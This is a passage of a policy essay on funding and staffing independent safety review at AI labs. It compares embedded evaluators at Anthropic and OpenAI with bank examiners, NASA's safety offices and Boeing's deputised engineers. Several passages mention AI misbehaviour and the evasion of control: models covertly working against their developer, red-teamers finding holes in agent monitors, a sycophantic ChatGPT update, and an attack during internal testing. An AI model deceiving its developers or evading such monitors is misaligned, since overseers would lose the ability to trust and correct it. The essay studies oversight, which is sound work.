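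The bonus for accuracy was the only part of the new system that started separately. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

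Moving a safety unit's budget from leadership to the board would therefore copy only one part of the Gujarat system. Copying the rest would require someone outside the lab to choose the assessors and someone else to repeat a sample of their tests. Repeating a hacking test is feasible if the lab keeps the same version of the model. But nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe the way a college can measure smoke, so paying assessors for accuracy would work for test scores but not for the judgements reviewers base on them. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model.

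Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings. They warn that two years may have been too short for the colleges and auditors to start colluding.

### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that funding was one reason NASA's safety staff had been largely silent about the danger. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety offices at NASA's centres, so programmes could "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The board concluded that this made it harder for safety staff to give independent advice and report problems.

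NASA had received similar warnings. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but safety staff at the centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, advised NASA to fund these staff centrally. NASA still hadn't done so when Columbia was lost.

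The engineers studying the foam strike also lacked evidence, because managers turned down their request for pictures of Columbia in orbit. They had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage. A safety unit that can't test a model with its safeguards removed is in much the same position.

The board's report is an expert judgement about one organisation, so it can't show that safety staff with their own budget would have spoken up. The board also blamed schedule pressure, poor communication and overconfidence after many earlier foam strikes had done no serious harm. It contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which keeps technical authority and its funding separate from managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. But the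 Navy also trained its staff relentlessly and encouraged them to disagree, so separate funding can't fully explain its safety record.

The board recommended a new technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to allow exceptions to technical standards, and it would independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

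An internal NASA review treated the lack of independence as an agency-wide problem. NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, NASA gave much of the authority's work to engineering and safety staff at its centres. Its project rules came to require that people with this authority be funded from outside the projects they check. Congress told the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a senior committee, to report every year on whether NASA was following the Columbia recommendations. NASA says the panel is still legally required to check this.

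In May 2026 NASA's associate administrator also became its chief engineer. NASA (2026) says this will protect the autonomy of important engineering decisions. But the change also gives the top engineering job to the executive who manages the heads of the centres, as part of a reorganisation meant to speed up missions. The conflict between speed and independent engineering decisions may be smaller than it sounds, because the departments that run the missions now report to the administrator, not the associate administrator.

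### Four ways to fund a safety unit

The simplest option is for the board to set a ring-fenced budget that leadership can't cut or spend on anything else. The board could fix it for three years at a time, with a minimum amount of compute for each model. The main objection is that the board may not be independent of leadership. A fixed formula would partly address this, because the board would have to vote openly to cut the budget instead of accepting leadership's figures each year.

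A second option is an endowment, which would fit Caputo's proposal for funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. His example is the Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest on government securities instead of money from Congress. If a safety unit costs $100 million a year and its fund can safely spend 4% annually, the lab would have to set aside $2.5 billion, only about 1% of what Anthropic employees' equity was worth at the company's listing price. The fund should hold government bonds or other companies' shares, because if it held the lab's shares, the unit would lose money whenever its warnings hurt the lab.

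However, an endowment can't guarantee access to a model, because the lab would still control the model and most of the chips that could run it securely. An endowment could also fund an ineffective unit for decades. The board could address this by keeping the power to replace the unit's head for poor work, subject to the same protections against dismissal that other reviewers would have.

The third option, an industry levy, comes closest to the Gujarat system. Each lab would pay a percentage of its revenue into a common pool, and a public body would choose assessors and pay them from it. A levy of 0.5% would have cost OpenAI about $65 million on its 2025 revenue. With so few labs, one company might supply a large part of the pool and threaten to leave if it disliked the assessments. Making the levy compulsory would solve this, as long as labs couldn't choose which body to pay. Before the 2008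 financial crisis, American lenders could change their federal supervisor, and the fees they paid, by changing the type of bank they were, as the large mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007.

Donors can fund outside evaluators without waiting for a law. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. The credits are less worrying than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, but a lab could still make an evaluation worse by offering fewer. Relying on donations is also a problem when the donors got rich from the labs.

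### Donations from Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many other employees could become large donors. AI safety is a likely cause for them to support. Critics worry that the organisations meant to check Anthropic will come to depend on people who made their money there.

The sums are far larger than what evaluators spend. At the listing price, four fifths of Dario Amodei's stake was worth about $15.9 billion. That would fund METR for about a thousand years if each of its 31 staff cost $500,000 a year, including overheads.

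If donors mostly supported evaluators whose work fitted Anthropic's approach, those evaluators could hire more people, while groups that wanted to halt frontier development stayed small. The field would then drift towards the donors' opinions, much as a safety unit can drift through hiring, even if every researcher were honest and no donor asked for favourable findings.

One reply is that Anthropic's employees disagree about AI risk, and some may pay for harsh criticism of the company. This is plausible, but they share an employer, many friends and a financial interest, so their donations could still be biased in the same direction. Another reply is that governments and foundations with no ties to the labs also fund safety work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, doesn't need donations. If such funding grows quickly enough, money from Anthropic's shareholders will matter less. The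 strongest reply is that if evaluators refuse the money and nobody replaces it, the labs will face less outside checking.

Selling the shares before donating the proceeds would help, since the value of the gift would no longer depend on Anthropic's success. But the donor might still own other shares and would still have colleagues there. Donors would do better to give to a fund whose managers choose the recipients without consulting them and promise several years' money in advance. That would separate the people who pay from the people who choose, as the Gujarat experiment did, provided the managers didn't come from the donors' own circle.

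The bias could also make evaluators too harsh on a donor's competitors. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic might welcome a damning report on OpenAI, and OpenAI could easily dismiss such a report if the evaluator got most of its money from Anthropic's shareholders. Evaluators could publish how much they receive from people with a stake in each lab and limit the amount per lab to, say, 10% of their budget. An evaluator that lost all its Anthropic donors after a critical report could still pay nine tenths of its staff.

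## Can staff seconded from governments or outside evaluators do the job?

Even a safety unit with its own budget is made up of the lab's employees. A lab could instead bring in people who work for someone else. In a secondment, an employee works temporarily at another organisation but stays under contract to her own employer, so the organisation she examines can't dismiss her or set her pay. Bank supervisors have posted staff inside large American banks for decades, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, deputised Boeing employees to check the company's aircraft.

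| | Resident bank examiner | Deputised Boeing employee | METR employee at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs and pays her? | The bank supervisor | Boeing | METR |
| Who directs her work? | The bank supervisor | Boeing's managers, on the regulator's behalf | METR |
| Who can end her posting? | The bank supervisor | Boeing or the regulator | METR, or Anthropic by withdrawing access |
| What gives her access? | The law | Her job at Boeing | An agreement with Anthropic |

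### Examiners inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest Wall Street banks, and its examiners have often worked in those banks' offices. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. After interviewing about two dozen people at the New York Fed, Beim concluded that examiners deferred to the banks, that managers' search for consensus weakened findings, and that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

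Beim's evidence came from interviews at one institution, so it can't separate the effect of working inside a bank from the effect of the New York Fed's own culture. An examiner's fear of contradicting a superior has little to do with whether the examiner works inside a bank. Beim recommended hiring experts who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists who joined the New York Fed after the crisis. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs in late 2011, and she concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed said it based personnel decisions on performance, and it categorically rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman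 said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because her claim fell outside the whistleblower law she had used, and an appeals court agreed. Neither court decided whether her account was true.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in 2014. In one, after a meeting about a deal that her superior had called "legal but shady", a colleague worries that criticism might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. The exchange is a small part of the recordings Segarra chose to make, but it shows that an examiner with a legal right to a bank's records can still feel dependent on the bank's goodwill, presumably because he has to know which records to ask for.

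If Segarra is right, secondment protected her from Goldman but not from her own employer. Her managers had their own relationship with the bank to maintain. At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley said a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat, which suggests a cooperative view of the job. An outside evaluator could face the same problem if the evaluator's managers feared losing access to a lab over a harsh finding.

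### Boeing's deputised employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. The agency used to choose these employees individually. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office overseeing them had around 45 staff.

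In 2016, while seeking approval for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed employees whom the FAA had deputised. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% said they feared consequences if they reported it. A committee of the House of Representatives published these figures in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and an engineer can feel pressure without giving in to it. But the committee also found that four deputised employees knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a fault in new flight-control software, a delay he considered catastrophic. None of the four told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

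A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each deputised employee and give her an adviser on its own staff, and lets it fine a company that interferes with her work. Boeing also changed how it managed the group. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed under the law found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to furlough.

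The following year the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of violations. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a deputised colleague, who had found that a 737 MAX didn't meet the standards, to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The reforms may have helped, since the colleague had evidently reached the right conclusion and the FAA found out about the pressure, but they hadn't stopped managers from applying it.

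Deputising a lab's own reviewers would use people who already know the models and give them a legal duty to someone other than leadership. But Boeing's engineers could point to published airworthiness standards when a manager disagreed with them. A deputised AI reviewer would often have only her own judgement, and the manager pressing her to change it would still set her salary.

### METR at Anthropic

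Anthropic's arrangement with METR began as a promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026. He compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows that information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

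The six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to the article, Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

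Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in tier 3. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in tier 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, and an evaluator who thinks it has redacted too much can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms seem to have been hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could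 publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR had already shown how redaction works in practice when it published two reports on 5 November, based on internal data that Anthropic had supplied over about 11 weeks and on staff interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this review was separate from the embedded programme. But METR and Anthropic negotiated similar rights for both.

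METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later, so METR was willing to disagree with its host at an awkward time, and Anthropic allowed it to do so.

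Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give rivals a roadmap and worsen the risks METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company with something to hide. METR could say how much was missing and describe some of it, which helps guard against misleading cuts, but readers still have to take its word for what the missing evidence showed.

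That matters more for AI than for a company's accounts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify cleanly. An accountant can tell the public that a company followed the rules, but METR mostly offers its judgement, which other researchers can't improve on if they can't see what it is based on.

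The team's size is another limitation, with one METR person for about every 880 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He added that Anthropic's comparison with banks weakens its case, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. John Strand, another security specialist quoted in the article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

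They can both be right, because a small team can find some problems but is bad at ruling out others. Suppose six evaluators have time to read a tenth of a lab's test records, chosen at random. They have an 88% chance of seeing a problem at least once if it appears in 20 records, but only a 27% chance if it appears in three. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If they had found none, that would have been weak evidence that the system was safe.

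### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different subject:

- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models covertly work against the company, during training, testing and internal use.
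- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after training.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

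Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December on OpenAI's premises. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

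Checking assessors for conflicts of interest is sensible, but a company that runs the check on its own assessors could use it as a pretext to reject a tough one. Transluce partly addresses the same problem with access. It can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Assessors could also report when OpenAI rejects one of their colleagues and how this affected their conclusions.

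The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about the models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal test, so the public will know least about a stage at which serious harm has already happened. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee has badly needed information that doesn't come through OpenAI's leadership, but this information will help only if the committee is willing to act on it.

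An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. If an employee tells an Apollo assessor that her team cut a test short to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to a statement quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets leadership block staff testimony that no document supports. That includes testimony about undocumented pressure, which is what an outsider would most need to hear about from staff.

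After the October dismissals, few employees are likely to approach Apollo without approval, since Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. One benefit of the list of approved contacts is that the people on it know they are allowed to talk. A better rule would let any employee speak privately to an assessor and make the assessor responsible for protecting company secrets.

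Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's protocols also require disclosure of conflicts of interest, set cooling-off periods and give the company time to respond before publication. The September principles, described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), had already called for time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it could also keep the public from learning that a model is deceptive until after its release.

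Critics compare these arrangements with what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support most of its criticism. The article also notes that OpenAI describes the scope of METR's work as "less expansive" than METR proposed. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company is giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, NPR reported. A spokesperson said OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

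Assessors also have little time. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, two of its employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Four months or six weeks should allow more careful work, but the assessors will leave at about the time they have learned where to look.

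### Evaluators with commercial ties

In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do the work, which includes attacking new models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

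A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't seem operationally independent of Anthropic if thousands of its staff work with Anthropic's product. American law restricts this sort of relationship in auditing. In the year before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit.

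Anthropic conceded that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and said it was paying directly because neither exists yet. Accenture's size also helps. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would add only about 0.3% to its revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it could survive losing the contract much more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main client. But Faculty's managers may care a great deal about a contract that matters little to Accenture as a whole. For now, Accenture seems more like a contractor than an independent check, since Anthropic says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

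OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But cooling-off periods normally apply to individuals who change jobs, so they would do little about a lab that buys its assessor. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

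Evaluators have started to write their own standards. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. None of this binds a lab that prefers an easier evaluator, but a common format would make it obvious when one lab offered worse terms than another. METR has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so their terms can already be compared, and Anthropic's are clearly better.

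### Could a government send the staff?

Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is known to have seconded staff to a lab or taken staff on secondment from one. Both test models, some before release, under voluntary agreements. People have moved between the labs and the institutes by changing employer, as Geoffrey Irving did when he left Google DeepMind.

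Unlike a METR employee, a government secondee wouldn't depend on donors for her salary, and a lab might hesitate to turn away a state that could regulate it. But a British official at OpenAI would have no more legal right to be there than METR has, so the company could still end the visit. The institute had only about 50 technical staff in 2025, and sending six to each of three labs would have taken more than a third of them. The European Union's AI Office has powers closer to a bank supervisor's. Under the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including the source code. But this right covers only the model, and a resident examiner also needs to see how the company makes decisions.

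Secondments from labs to governments are riskier than the reverse. An OpenAI employee on loan to a government institute would bring valuable knowledge, but she would expect to return to OpenAI and might keep her unvested shares while she was away. The institute could still use her to teach its staff or design tests for other kinds of model, but it shouldn't let her help assess models from OpenAI or its rivals.

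### What secondees still depend on

A secondee's strongest protection is that she has a job to return to. A METR employee who annoys Anthropic doesn't lose salary or equity, which are most of what the lab's own reviewer would risk. This doesn't protect her if her home employer punishes her, as Segarra says the New York Fed did. It also protects her less if she would rather work for the host, and METR's staff could probably earn much more at Anthropic. METR should therefore judge its embedded staff on the quality of their findings, and let them publish a dissent if their managers soften a report.

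Secondment does little to make staff less dependent on the host lab for information. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. This goes too far, because METR can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic and could tell the public if the company threw it out. The threat of going public would be much weaker if nobody was paying attention, or if Anthropic let METR's access dwindle without formally ending it. A contract could help by fixing the length of a posting and requiring the lab to give public reasons for ending it early, though only a law could stop the lab from refusing to renew the posting.

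Loyalty may be the hardest problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. He thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. Some METR employees may therefore already have the ties that lead to cultural capture when they arrive at the lab, and rotating them through different postings wouldn't remove those ties.

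One of Anthropic's security rules could make this worse. Clubic reports that the embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it learns. The rule protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also leaves the six evaluators able to discuss their hardest judgements only with one another and with Anthropic's staff. Beim's interviewees described how quickly examiners could adopt a bank's outlook, even when they had colleagues outside the bank to talk to. METR could reduce the risk by clearing one or two senior people, who stay in its own offices and have no friends at Anthropic, to read the evidence before the team settles on a conclusion.

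## Does an independent control unit change what an organisation does?

Fixed terms, separate budgets and outside employers are worthwhile only if independent reviewers change what a lab does. Independence could backfire by isolating a safety unit, so that its careful reports have no effect on decisions. The best evidence comes from banks, which have had risk departments for decades, some much stronger than others.

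### Stronger risk functions at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they combined six measures into a Risk Management Index:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer (CRO), responsible for risk across the whole company
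- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, excluding shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The weights came from a statistical method that gave more weight to measures that tended to rise and fall together. The pay ratio, which averaged 31%, was meant to measure the CRO's standing in the company. But banks must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in only about a fifth of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli used a stand-in, usually just below the pay of the fifth-best-paid executive.

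The study measured a bank's extreme risk as the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The typical fall was 4.7%. Between banks, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5.4% smaller fall the following year, or about 4.4%. Within the same bank over time, it was associated with a 13.2% smaller fall, or about 4.1%.

Banks with a higher index before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. They seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size, so it is unclear what the stronger risk departments prevented.

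A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful chief risk officer, without the officer making any difference. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out lasting differences in culture as the explanation, but not a change of attitude after a scare, which might lead a bank to cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time.

To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the years after Russia's 1998 financial crisis, when American banks generally strengthened their risk departments. They predicted each bank's later index from the average change at other banks of similar size, which the bank's own attitude couldn't have caused. A higher predicted index still went with lower extreme risk. However, banks of similar size may also have faced similar markets and rules in later years, which could also explain the result. A further test that accounted for each bank's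 extreme risk in the previous two years gave the same result. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes can't explain the whole link between the index and risk, but accept that they probably explain part of it.

Within the same bank over time, the pay ratio alone had no significant link with extreme risk. Paying a lab's head of safety more would therefore probably achieve little without the other sources of authority.

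### Reporting to the board

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared banks by whom their chief risk officer (CRO) reported to. They expected chief executives seeking growth to clash with CROs seeking to limit risk. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than other banks, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse. In a larger sample of 372 banks, whether the CRO was a member of the executive board made no clear difference to share returns.

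These results support having a lab's head of safety report to the board, but they depend on very few banks. Of the 85 with information on reporting lines, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. Ellul and Yerramilli got similar results when they added reporting to the board to their index, but this doesn't separate the effect of the reporting line from the effects of the index's other components.

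Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis and, in some comparisons, did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed at the time. Similarly, a head of safety at an AI lab gains little from reporting to the board instead of the chief executive if the board is just as eager for a release.

### When the law required a risk officer

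After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used these rules as a natural experiment on 94 banks. It compared banks that had to change because of the law with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

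Neither the committees nor the chief risk officers reduced risk, and one of the two comparisons gave weak evidence that having a chief risk officer increased it. Banks did become less risky after the law, but apparently for other reasons.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues' study is a better test of cause and effect than Ellul and Yerramilli's, but it measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer (CRO), while Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measured how much power the CRO and the risk committee had. A bank can obey the law by appointing a CRO whom nobody has to listen to. Together, the results suggest that a law requiring every lab to have a safety unit would do little unless it also gave the unit some power.

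How a board uses its risk staff may also matter. *Risk governance* found that American banks performed better after their boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which set in advance how much risk a bank is willing to take. The danger thresholds in the labs' frameworks serve a similar purpose, though a lab can rewrite them.

A safety unit could also make everyone else less careful. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. An engineer at an AI lab might similarly check her own work less thoroughly because she knows the safety unit will look at it later.

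Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* that good risk management adds value by letting a company take on riskier projects, so an increase in risk doesn't always mean that a control unit has failed. A lab that can reliably detect misbehaviour in its models might reasonably release one that it would otherwise have held back. But a lab's leadership has less reason to heed a warning than a bank's does, because a bank's risk department protects the bank's own money, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the lab.

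### How risk managers gain influence

*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two British-based banks for five years. It attributes their influence partly to personal connections with decision makers, but mainly to "toolmaking", which means adopting, using and adapting tools. Executives have little time, and risk managers compete with other specialists for their attention. If executives use a risk manager's tool in their own planning, her expertise affects decisions even in meetings she doesn't attend. A risk department with a secure budget and a direct line to the board could still have little influence if it knew few decision makers and nobody else used its tools.

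In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its automated tests and a trial with users looked good, and it had no release test for flattery. The testers had been free to voice their doubts, so more independence might not have helped, but a test that measured flattery might have. OpenAI said it would add one.

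Toolmaking can weaken oversight because a tool gives a reviewer influence only if the people she checks are willing to use it. She might leave an awkward question out of her test so that product managers don't abandon it. The personal connections that give her influence can also lead to cultural capture.

### Building safeguards and judging them

AI labs have a good argument for putting safety staff inside research teams. OpenAI made this argument when it closed its Superalignment team. Much of a model's behaviour depends on the data developers choose and what they reward in training. A safety researcher on the training team can change a badly designed reward before the main training run starts. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can only ask for filters, more training or a delay, all of which leadership is more likely to resist.

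The usual argument for an independent unit is that the person who builds a safeguard shouldn't be the only one to judge it. Suppose an engineer designs a monitor to catch misbehaving AI agents and tests it on 20 attacks, all of which she had in mind while designing it. The monitor stops 19. A colleague who had no part in the design then tries 20 different attacks, and the monitor stops only 11. The engineer would honestly have reported a success rate of 95%, but the rate across all 40 attacks is 75%. In practice, METR's staff found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI within three weeks.

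Both arguments are right, because they concern different jobs. Safety research develops methods for making models safer and benefits from closeness to the developers, while safety review needs independence to decide whether those methods have worked well enough for a particular model. A good reviewer can discover before the release that a researcher was too optimistic about her method, but if the reviewer is too optimistic, the public may be the first to find out. Leadership can also distort research, for example by favouring projects that improve products, but this is less likely to lead directly to a release decision based on false reassurance.

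OpenAI has long had the same units do development work and assess risks. According to Stan, Johannes Heidecke's work as head of safety systems covered alignment, the reward systems used to train models, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The Preparedness team also designed ways to contain the risks it assessed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI's reviewers were therefore judging some of their own unit's work even before the July 2026 reorganisation put safety under a research executive.

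A lab could separate the jobs while keeping its reviewers on site. The nuclear inspectors described earlier work at the plant every day, but the plant can't dismiss them or set their pay. A lab's reviewers could attend design meetings and see early versions of a model while a board committee controlled their jobs. Giving early advice creates a smaller conflict of interest, because a reviewer who has recommended a safeguard may not want to discover that it doesn't work. For much the same reason, American law bars accounting firms from designing the financial information systems of companies they audit. A unit of five could have one reviewer advise the developers and another judge the result.

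### When safety staff changed a release

There are few documented cases in which a lab's safety staff delayed or stopped a model, and most of what is known about those cases comes from the lab itself.

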